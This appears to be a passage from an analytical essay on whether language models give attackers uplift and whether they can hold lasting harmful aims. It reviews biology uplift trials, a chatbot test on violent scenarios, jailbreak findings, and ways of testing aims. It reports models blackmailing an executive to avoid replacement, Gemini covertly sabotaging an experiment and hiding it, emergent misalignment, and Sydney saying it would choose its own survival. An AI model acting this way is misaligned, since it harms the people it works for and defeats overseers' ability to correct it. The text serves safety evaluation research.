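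With only 12 teams, the exercise could have detected a large benefit from using a model but not a modest one. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans written without one, with a p-value of 0.64. If that p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the data are consistent with a model making plans anywhere from about a point worse to most of a point better.

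OpenAI ran a larger study in the same year. It recruited 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and gave them research tasks related to making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

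By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 trials gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier studies for using samples as small as 8 to 10 people. In groups that small, a few unusually able participants can change the average a lot.

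Models improved between 2024 and 2025, which probably explains part of the difference. But the studies also used different tasks, people and marking schemes, so we can't infer a trend from the three results.

In all three studies the output was a document, and a plan can earn full marks for describing a procedure that its writer would get wrong on the first attempt. Markers may also give credit for the way models write. Zhang and colleagues found that people with access to models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and set out their reasoning in lists far more often, although the answers were slightly less clear. A marking scheme that rewards visible structure would score such an answer higher even if it contained nothing new.

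### The same generation of models on a screen and at the bench

Two studies published in February 2026 come close to separating knowing how to do something from being able to do it. Both tested novices with models of roughly the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants worked at a screen in one study and in a laboratory in the other.

In the screen study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one worked on eight sets of hard biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. People with models were "4.16× more accurate" than people with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the gain in accuracy. Accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and just over 17 percent with models, a little more than a threefold increase.

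Models can help novices a great deal. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with models scored 27.7 percent and experts without them scored 22.2 percent. But the experts had at most half an hour per question and might have done better with more time. Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices evidently did not use some of the good advice they received.

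The models didn't help on one set of problems, for which Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the scientific paper describing the method they needed. People with only the internet scored 58 percent, and those who also had models scored 53 percent. Mistakes in running that part of the study make the comparison less reliable, but it fits the idea that much of a model's uplift consists of finding the right source, so someone who already has the source gains little. The same would apply to a user with a relevant job or book.

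*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices doing such work by hand. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff who assessed their work did not know who had used a model.

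The tasks used a harmless virus to model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. To complete the core sequence, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus.

Four of the 77 people with models finished (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives no sign that models helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

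So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues later calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without, and the subject experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent, but both groups of participants did much worse.

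The partial results look better for the models:

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model multiplies a novice's success at a typical task by about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial to test than as a finding.

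In the ten-step example, when advice helps with the easy steps but not the hard one, people get further but are no more likely to finish. That is roughly what happened here, and the hard step seems to have been assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them submitted their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things.

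Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants who had a model came to see it as less helpful, while those without one became more convinced that it would have helped them. People without a model, and reviewers too, may therefore overestimate how much a plan helps the person who has it.

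The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory, were paid for their time and did not have to obtain supplies. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, might already have some training and would care more about the outcome than a paid participant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped to fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

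### What novices' results leave open about skilled attackers

The trial's result applies to beginners, and a skilled person may get more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and can fit good advice into work they already understand. In OpenAI's study, the biologists gained more than the students, though chance could explain the difference. An expert also starts closer to success, and someone who can already do nine of ten steps might need only a good answer about the tenth.

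Developers warned in 2026 that skilled, well-resourced attackers pose the higher risk. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough resources can get past Anthropic's deployed filters with almost no loss in answer quality. They advise against assuming that a jailbroken model gives little uplift unless someone has tested that particular model, jailbreak and task.

This warning is consistent with the laboratory result. Zhu and colleagues tested how well a model still answers questions after a jailbreak, while Hong and colleagues tested what beginners can do with a model that needs no jailbreak. A model could answer every question correctly, and most beginners using it might still be unable to keep cells alive.

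Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of models released in 2026, with either novices or trained biologists. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. Models have improved since the summer of 2025, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Both changes should increase uplift, but the gap between the screen study and the laboratory trial shows that it is risky to infer the size of the increase from test scores.

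A trial that settled the matter would need several hundred people, or easier tasks that more people could finish. With a success rate near 6 percent, it would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Such a trial would take months, and the developers would probably have released newer models by the time it ended.

### What the test of ten chatbots measured

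In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots. The test did not measure whether chatbots make attackers more capable, though many people took the results as evidence that they do.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that between November and December 2025, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The testers first posed as users planning an attack, then asked about places to target and weapons to use, according to the centre's own summary, reprinted in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Greenberg reports that the centre looked for "actionable information" on those two subjects.

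Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. Perplexity assisted in all of its replies and Meta AI in 97 percent. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped, and Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76 percent of its replies. Character.AI's chatbot encouraged violence in seven cases.

These percentages measure willingness, meaning how often a chatbot answered after the user showed signs of intending harm. To measure uplift, the researchers would also have needed testers who tried to get the same information without a chatbot, and a way to judge whether the chatbot's information made an attack more likely to succeed.

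Security Management mentions that ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to testers posing as users interested in school violence. Many schools put such maps online for parents, so the uplift may have been close to zero. Perplexity is built around web search, so the testers could presumably have found much of what it gave them by searching the web themselves. Conversely, a chatbot that refuses 95 percent of such requests could provide a great deal of uplift in the remaining 5 percent if it is the attacker's only source for what they need.

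Imran Ahmed, who runs the centre, wrote that a user can move within minutes "from a vague impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan". The testers had no such impulse, so the test can't show how a chatbot's answers affect somebody who does. Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour, and with only 18 scenarios, small differences between chatbots mean little. The developers may also have changed their models since December 2025.

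The test still has some value. Giving a parent a map of a school is harmless, but if a boy asking for one has hinted that he wants to attack the school, a person in the chatbot's place would be expected to stop and ask questions. For attacks that need little skill, refusing or trying to dissuade the user may do more good than withholding public facts. Encouragement is dangerous because it might strengthen a user's commitment, even if it doesn't make him more capable.

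A model can provide uplift only if it complies with requests and has the relevant knowledge. The test is consistent with the biology research on compliance. In the screen study, about 90 percent of the people with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

### When the model can carry out the steps

When a chatbot writes a plan, a person has to carry it out, but an agent can use its tools to do some of the work. For example, an agent with a computer and an internet connection can immediately start carrying out a plan to break into a company's network.

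The first famous example, ChaosGPT, was mostly for show. An anonymous user set it up in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models choose their own next steps and use tools such as web search. The user gave it the goal of destroying humanity. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted hostile remarks about humanity on Twitter, but it got no further. Because the user wrote the goal, the episode is little help in deciding whether a model can have a goal of its own.

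ChaosGPT was harmless because it lost track of what it was doing and had access to little more than a search engine and a social media account. Neither limit is permanent. Evaluators in 2026 test agents by giving them a multi-step attack to carry out in a closed network and recording how far they get. The strongest agents can complete some of these attacks without human help. If an agent that capable had access to real systems and wrote a text like ChaosGPT's, it would deserve a much more serious response.

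Agents can also retry much faster than people. In the laboratory trial, a failed attempt could set a participant back days, while an agent can often start again in minutes. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent, since an agent may repeat the same mistake and the target may notice the failures and block it. Still, a low success rate per attempt may be less reassuring for an agent than for a person.

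What an agent can do depends heavily on what its user or developer has connected it to. An agent with no money can't buy anything, and one without a password may first have to get past the login page. Physical steps still need a person or a machine. An agent might order supplies or write instructions for somebody it has hired, but it can't yet provide the hands-on skill that most people in the laboratory trial lacked. Hong and colleagues note that their results don't cover models connected to automated laboratory equipment, which could make up for some of that missing skill.

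Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more in agents than in chatbots. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse lost about 40 percent of its performance on a biology task for agents. This may be because small errors build up over many steps. An earlier test of agents, AgentHarm, found little loss, but it used only one jailbreak, as Nikolić and colleagues note. There is too little evidence to treat the loss as a safeguard.

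An agent's log gives a reviewer evidence that a chat doesn't. It should list the commands the agent ran and the replies from other systems, so the reviewer can compare what the agent wrote with what happened. In an invented variant of the warehouse case, an agent with access to the user's email writes that it has obtained the night-shift rota and ordered a weapon. The log shows that the rota request got no answer and that the shop's website rejected the payment, so the agent has obtained neither the rota nor the weapon. If the log instead contains an order number, the reviewer should ask the shop to confirm the order and stop the delivery.

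## What it would take for a model to intend a plan

An agent's log can show that it ordered a weapon, but not that it was pursuing its own aim. If it ordered the weapon because a user told it to, stopping the user removes the danger. But if the model has a persistent intent, meaning an aim that it keeps across time and situations and that steers what it does, it could also order a weapon while working for someone who never asked for one.

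Philosophers and computer scientists define intention in different ways, and a single reply from a model can meet one definition and fail another.

### Three definitions

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want both to see a film on Friday evening and to stay at home. Once she intends to see the film, she has settled the matter, and the intention starts to shape her other decisions. She has to work out how to get to the cinema, and she turns down a dinner invitation for the same evening without weighing it from scratch. She also keeps the intention until Friday unless she has a reason to reconsider, such as falling ill.

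The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of this idea into logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They start from a persistent goal. An agent x has a persistent goal that p should come true when

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

GOAL marks what x has chosen to pursue, BEL marks what x believes, and □¬p means that p will never be true. In words, x is pursuing p, believes that p isn't true yet, and won't give up the goal before believing that p has come true or never will. An intention is a persistent goal to do something knowingly.

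An agent that followed this definition exactly would be fanatical, so Cohen and Levesque also define a version in which the goal depends on a reason. Under that version, a man fetching a ladder for his neighbour can stop when he learns that the neighbour no longer needs it.

Both of those definitions look forward to what the agent will do. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, look instead at why an agent chose the action it took. An agent that chose action a intended outcome o if some other action a′ would have been just as good for it, had a′ been certain to bring about o as well:

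U(a) ≤ U(a′ | o assured)

Here U is how well the agent expects to do by its own standards. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The full definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice, so it also covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

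An observer usually can't see what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues add a test that relies only on behaviour. The observer makes the outcome certain and checks whether the agent acts differently. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it began dropping hints. GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

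### One reply from the warehouse conversation

In the invented conversation, the model ends by listing the steps of an armed attack under the heading "Your plan". By Bratman's definition, the model shows little sign of intending the attack. Some of its earlier choices constrained later ones, since it kept the weapon when it moved the attack to a Friday. But anyone helping to write a crime story would do the same to keep the plot consistent. If the user had then asked for a lasagne recipe, the model would probably have supplied one and never returned to the plan.

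Once the user logs off, the model does no more work on the plan for Friday. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that current models produce no behaviour until prompted. Unless the chatbot has a memory feature, the user's next conversation starts without the plan.

The model may not have settled on a plan even while it was writing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot normally picks nothing and only has to keep each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

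We can read the made-up reruns of the warehouse conversation the same way. The attack on the whole night shift rarely came up, so the model can't have been committed to it beforehand. A weapon appeared in most replies to the user's original message, which suggests a strong tendency but not a decision. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit itself to an object by writing it down where the user can't see it. Many newer models write out private reasoning before they reply, so a reviewer would want to read that too.

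The strict version of Cohen and Levesque's definition also excludes the warehouse reply, because the model would drop the plan if the user changed the subject. The version that ties a goal to a reason fits better, since one could describe the model as having the goal of producing the plan for as long as the user wants it. A helper behaves the same way, and this gives no reason to think the model would keep the goal without the user.

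Ward and colleagues' definition is the easiest for the model to meet. Suppose the model writes a list when asked, but stops doing so when a tester edits the request to say that the user already has one saved. By their definition, the model intended the user to have a list. To test separately whether it intended anybody to get hurt, the tester could have the user mention that somebody else put the supervisor in hospital last night. If the model still wrote the same plan, hurting the supervisor was not by itself its reason for writing it.

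A changed reply would be harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues ran into this when they asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive. It did so, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, their test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it taught him by accident. Or it may have recognised them all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case it may have taught him intentionally. News of an attack on the supervisor could change the model's reply for similar reasons.

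Ward and colleagues accept that the test also covers many systems. Even a thermostat might pass, since it stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed. They think the test suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent, and they admit that it is unclear how much language models behave like one.

### Aims that last without memory

A model that forgets each conversation could still have a lasting aim. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its replies, are the same in every conversation, so a tendency stored in them doesn't need to be remembered. A man who lost his memory every night but woke each morning with the same grudge against his neighbour, the same knowledge and the same temper would probably work out a similar plan every day. The neighbour would have good reason to be afraid of him, even though Bratman might not call that an intention,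 because the man never carries a commitment from one day to the next.

Trained models do have preferences of this kind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads for a simple probability problem and tails for a request for help with mass poisoning. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model continues the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The effect held across many variations of the test, but before its assistant training, the model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

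Here the model was writing the user's words rather than its own reply, so its preference extended beyond the role its developer had trained. The preference was for avoiding harm, but a preference for causing harm could presumably persist in the same way.

A model's weights alone can't store its progress on a plan. A model with a lasting wish to hurt someone, but no memory, could not place an order on Monday and remember on Thursday to collect it. It would need a record of what it had done, and many agents have one. The program that runs an agent keeps calling the model, each time giving it the goal and an account of what has happened so far. Some agents also save notes in a file and read them at the start of the next session.

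The agent with access to the warehouse user's email might ask for the night-shift rota on Monday, get no answer and make a note to ask again. On Tuesday it might read the note and try another address. If it keeps trying until it gets the rota or finds that it can't, its behaviour fits Cohen and Levesque's definition. If it also turns down a task because the task would use up the money for the weapon, the plan is ruling out other options much as Bratman describes.

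The objection that nothing continues after a chat does not apply to an agent that stores its aim in a file. But the aim may belong to the whole system and not to the model, because deleting the file would also delete the aim. People rely on diaries and calendars too, though a person who loses a diary usually remembers the most important entries.

An aim that persists may still have come from a user, as ChaosGPT's did. To attribute a lasting harmful aim to the model itself, an investigator would need evidence that the aim comes back when nobody has put it in the instructions, the notes or the conversation.

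It isn't even clear what "the model itself" refers to. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states, if models have them, belong to one running copy, to a conversation or to something else. A copy might answer thousands of users, and a long conversation might pass between several copies. What would have to persist depends on which of these is the agent. A commitment that lasts for one conversation could meet Bratman's definition if the agent is the conversation, but might not if it is the set of weights.

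### Who, if anyone, wants the harm?

Shanahan and colleagues think it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's intentions. A model continues a conversation as a character in it plausibly would. The developer's instructions introduce that character, but a user may unintentionally draw the model into a very different part. When the model writes a threat, it is playing a character who threatens people. In their view it is "role-play all the way down", with no hidden person choosing the parts to serve its own ends.

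Summerfield and colleagues make a similar comparison with an actor. A man who plays a gangster convincingly doesn't show that he wants to break people's legs, and his performance doesn't predict what he will do outside the theatre. The comparison is a good warning against inferring too much from one scene, but it offers less reassurance, because an actor has a life and character outside the theatre that others can observe. If a model only ever plays roles, those roles are all the conduct it has, so it matters how often it plays a dangerous one.

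Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and they say it is unclear how that training affects their account. According to Dung and Thormann, researchers have also started to use "role-play" in many different and possibly contradictory ways. Two people who both call a reply role-play may therefore disagree about what caused it.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if, and only if, its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does, so they don't need to look for anything behind the role. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that this view could explain how a model uses a new name for something that no human writer has named. On this view, intentions don't require consciousness or intelligence, and even very simple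 creatures can have them.

This makes it easier for a model to have some intention, but no easier for it to have a violent one. The explanation has to fit what the model does in general, including what it would do in other circumstances. Supposing that the model wants the supervisor hurt explains the list, but not the lasagne recipe or the refusals in most other conversations. We can explain much more by supposing that it wants to give users what they seem to be asking for. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, would consider the model's internal representations of the world as well as its dispositions to act.

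If a supposed wish predicted a model's behaviour in thousands of unrelated situations, an interpretationist would say that the model had the wish, and that there was no further question of whether it was only acting. Shanahan and colleagues would still say the model was playing a role. They would disagree more about words than about what the model would do next.

Marks and colleagues extend the role-play idea to trained assistants. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and further training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They warn against attributing goals to the model but are willing to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. Because training builds the Assistant's traits into the weights, the same character should appear in every conversation. A harmful trait in the Assistant could therefore persist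 across conversations, unlike one in a role improvised for a single user.

Their account also explains why training a model to do one harmful thing can lead it to do others. When researchers train a model to put security flaws into code without being asked, it may start expressing a desire to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, the training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would sabotage code, who is also more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly malicious, because it is just following instructions when it writes the code.

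A model can express a sinister goal that did not come from its training as an assistant. Researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which were about not revealing its secret goal, so the idea of a secret came from them. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for the machine in stories about AI taking over. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged that goal. They conclude that the model took this particular goal from fictional AIs because the Assistant is also an AI.

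Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a trained model does. The model might be an agent that has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, in which case a violent reply from the Assistant would reveal little about those goals. Or the model might run the character much as an operating system runs a program, and have no goals of its own. Between these two possibilities, the model might learn a simple mechanism for switching characters, for instance to keep users engaged. A chatbot could then become adoring or threatening because drama keeps people talking, even if none of its characters aimed to do that.

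The available evidence counts somewhat against the mask idea. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file and showed no sign of a goal. But the coin test counts against the simplest version of the operating-system idea, because a preference appeared where the Assistant wasn't speaking.

### What Sydney's threats were evidence of

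In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Users knew it as Sydney, its internal code name. It threatened one user with blackmail, claimed to be in love with another and lamented its existence. According to Shanahan and colleagues, it told a user, Marvin von Hagen, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". It added that it hoped they could live together peacefully and it would never face that choice.

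Shanahan and colleagues apply their account to Sydney directly. This table's entries for the interpretationist and persona views are inferences from each view's general claims.

| View | Why the chatbot wrote threats | What to expect in other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The conversation led it to continue a familiar character, such as a rogue AI or a rejected lover | Different characters, depending on the user and the tone |
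| Interpretationist | It wanted to survive, if that explains its behaviour as a whole | Attempts to protect itself even when nobody mentions its survival |
| Persona selection | Its training left the Assistant with hostile traits, or the conversation drew it away from the Assistant | Hostility in many unrelated chats if it was a trait, or mainly in emotional ones if it had drifted |

The variety of the reports fits role-play best. Somebody with a settled aim tends to want the same thing from one day to the next, but different users met a blackmailer, a lover and a creature in despair. All of these are familiar from fiction. The wish to survive explains less than it first seems to, because a chatbot that wanted to stay switched on would have done better not to threaten people who could publish what it wrote. (People in a temper also say things that harm their own interests.)

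However, several users reached similar behaviour independently, so something in the model or in Microsoft's instructions made hostile characters fairly easy to bring out. Drift is one possible explanation. Marks and colleagues cite research showing that emotional conversations can move a model away from its normal state as an assistant, after which it behaves less like one.

The published cases don't show how readily Sydney made threats, because users had little reason to post its ordinary replies. Sydney had few ways to act on its threats, so its failure to carry any out is weak evidence that it didn't mean them.

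Ward and colleagues' test would not have settled the matter either. If Sydney had stopped threatening a user once he gave in, it would have met the test for intending to make him give in. But a model playing a blackmailer would also stop, since a competent blackmailer has no use for a threat that has already worked.

A character like Sydney can persist beyond its conversations without a memory feature and without having wanted to persist. A chatbot that can search the web can find news reports of its own earlier threats and continue from them. Later models may also learn about Sydney in training, and Marks and colleagues say that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters that current ones adopt.

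### When a character has real tools

A common reply to the role-play view is that a model playing a part can still do real damage if it has real tools. Shanahan and colleagues make this point themselves. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a customer it cheats out of his savings will take little comfort in learning that it was only playing a swindler. They add that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat.

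This is a good argument for taking precautions. A company that finds an agent with access to customers' accounts writing threats should cut off the access first and study the agent's motives later. Waiting for philosophers to agree on what an intention is would be reckless. The warehouse supervisor is in the same position, because an agent that orders a weapon for a story still places a real order.

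But the damage doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim. An agent can empty a bank account in one session and start the next without that aim. Persistence within the session proves little, because a determined character the model is playing would also try again when blocked. To choose a lasting remedy, the company needs to know whether the swindler came from one user's prompts or from a tendency in the weights. If it came from the prompts, blocking such prompts and restarting the agent may be enough. If the tendency is in the weights, restarting won't remove it, and every other copy of the model has it too.

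Tools can also make a role last beyond one conversation. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a character bent on survival would try to preserve, given that a chatbot has no body. It might try to protect the computers it runs on, or save the state of one conversation so that somebody could restore it later. An agent with access to its own notes could do something similar by writing down the character's goals and an instruction to continue. In the next session, it would read the file and resume the role. The system would then have an aim that persists and steers what it does, even if that aim began as part of a story.

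## Testing whether a model holds to a harmful aim

A model with a lasting harmful aim should return to it in new conversations where nobody has brought it up. One transcript can't show that, so evaluators run the model many more times and change one thing at a time.

Suppose the agent in the warehouse case writes that it will arrange for the supervisor to get hurt, although nobody asked it to. The table lists six tests an evaluator could run, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

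| Test | If the harmful output disappears | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | It was a rare result of random sampling | Something in this prompt or this model produces it regularly |
| Reword the prompt | A particular phrase was setting it off | It doesn't depend on the phrasing |
| Remove every instruction, note and old message that supplies the goal | The model was following or continuing what the prompt gave it | The aim may come from training |
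| Make the scene more realistic | The model was probably playing along with a story | It may do the same outside a test |
| Make the harm costly, or offer an easy alternative | The preference is weak | The model gives something up for it, as a committed person would |
| Provide working tools | The threat was only words, or the model lacked the skill | The words are some guide to what it does |

The evaluator can also compare the model's stated reasoning with its behaviour, which helps in interpreting the other results.

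It helps to know how often an agent makes a threat before testing whether it carries the threat out. If the agent makes the threat once in 500 runs, an evaluator who gives it tools, runs it 20 times and sees no attack has learned almost nothing.

### Sixty-four harmful plans in a thousand runs

In an invented example, an evaluator writes 20 wordings of the same request and runs each 50 times. Of the 1,000 replies, 64 contain a harmful plan. The table shows two ways those 64 plans could be distributed.

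| | One wording | The other 19 wordings together | All 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 45 of 50 (90%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |
| Even | 3 of 50 (6%) | 61 of 950 (6.4%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |

In the concentrated case, the evaluator has found a wording that triggers the harmful behavior. The developer should fix that, and may find that one phrase in the wording resembles the opening of a thriller. But the pooled rate of 6.4 percent doesn't describe the model's behavior under any of the wordings. It would have been 2 percent if the evaluator had left that wording out, and about 10 percent if the evaluator had added a second one like it.

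An even spread of harmful plans across wordings suggests a steady disposition, meaning that the model tends to write such plans however the user phrases the request. If every wording had a true rate of 6.4 percent, chance alone would still give some wordings one plan or none and others six or seven, but it would almost never give one wording 45.

Even a steady rate across all 20 wordings doesn't show that the aim is the model's own, because the wordings may share something that produces the plans, such as an instruction to stay in character.

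Sometimes no harmful output appears in any run. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For small p, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If 300 runs produce no harmful output, the upper bound is about 1 percent.

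That bound applies only to the model version, instructions, wording and tools the evaluator tested. Even if one wording produces no harmful plan in 300 runs, another could produce one nearly every time. If the evaluator picks 20 wordings at random and none produces a harmful plan, up to about 14 percent of all such wordings still might. The sample size for that estimate is 20, however many times the evaluator runs each wording.

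### Where the goal came from

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on harmful aims, shows why it matters who supplied the goal. Researchers at Anthropic deployed models from several developers at fictional companies and assigned them goals, such as serving American interests. In one scenario, the model received information that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and models sometimes blackmailed him.

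The model appeared to protect itself, in a scenario that gave it a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret to use against the person responsible for the threat. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by the researchers' own account, the scenario also ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that models will sometimes do serious harm to protect an assigned goal. To find out whether a model would have such a goal anyway, an evaluator has to run the scenario without assigning one.

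A goal can also reach the model through other parts of the prompt. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment the project leader ordered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those.

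The researchers did not instruct Gemini to interfere. But the scenario included old workplace messages in which the agent had already objected, so the model may have been continuing a role the researchers had written for it. An evaluator would also have to delete those messages to find out whether the objection was Gemini's own.

### Hostility that comes from training

A model can also be hostile when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Some models, for example, became malicious after training on insecure code. Jan Betley and colleagues described this broad effect of narrow training in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Summerfield and colleagues, who criticise much of the research on harmful aims, single out this study for its careful tests of when the behaviour appears.

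Given this finding, a threatening reply doesn't necessarily mean that somebody prompted the model to be hostile. A tendency from training can persist even when the prompt is reworded and any goal is removed from it.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used software to search for more cases in which a small set of ordinary-looking training examples changes how a model behaves on other subjects. One of the eight behaviours they searched for was threatening the user. They tested for this with 96 prompts, from everyday requests to quarrels in which the user insults the model.

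Before Ye and colleagues gave it extra training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B made no threats in 384 replies, four to each of 96 prompts. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its threat rate was about 0.8 percent, though replies to the same prompt are not fully independent. They trained the model on about 150 examples at a time and counted a set of examples as successful if the model made threats at a higher rate than before and in at least three replies, which could be as few as 3 of 96.

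The search found 6,575 successful sets across the eight behaviours, with more than 500 for each. Most also produced the behaviour in five other models. People were poor at spotting the danger in advance. When 21 machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the sets, they named a behaviour that the data caused in 63 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

These numbers don't show how often ordinary training makes a model hostile, because the software was searching for data that would have this effect. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Ye and colleagues tested only single replies, so they can't tell whether a model that threatens a user would continue to do so over a conversation.

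The training may not have given the model an aim, either. Many sets of examples also made it resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues think this happened because the model became more likely to engage with the question instead of giving a stock disclaimer. Some of the threats might have a similar cause.

An evaluator who finds that a newly trained model makes threats should run the same prompts on the version from before that training. If only the new version makes threats, the developer should examine the new training data before looking for a deeper motive.

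### Whether the model takes the scene to be real

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may act harmfully because the scenario seems to call for a villain. Evaluators can sort their runs by whether the model wrote that it might be in a test. In the research-agent scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote this in 12 of 20 runs. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, but these are far too few runs to show whether the rates differ.

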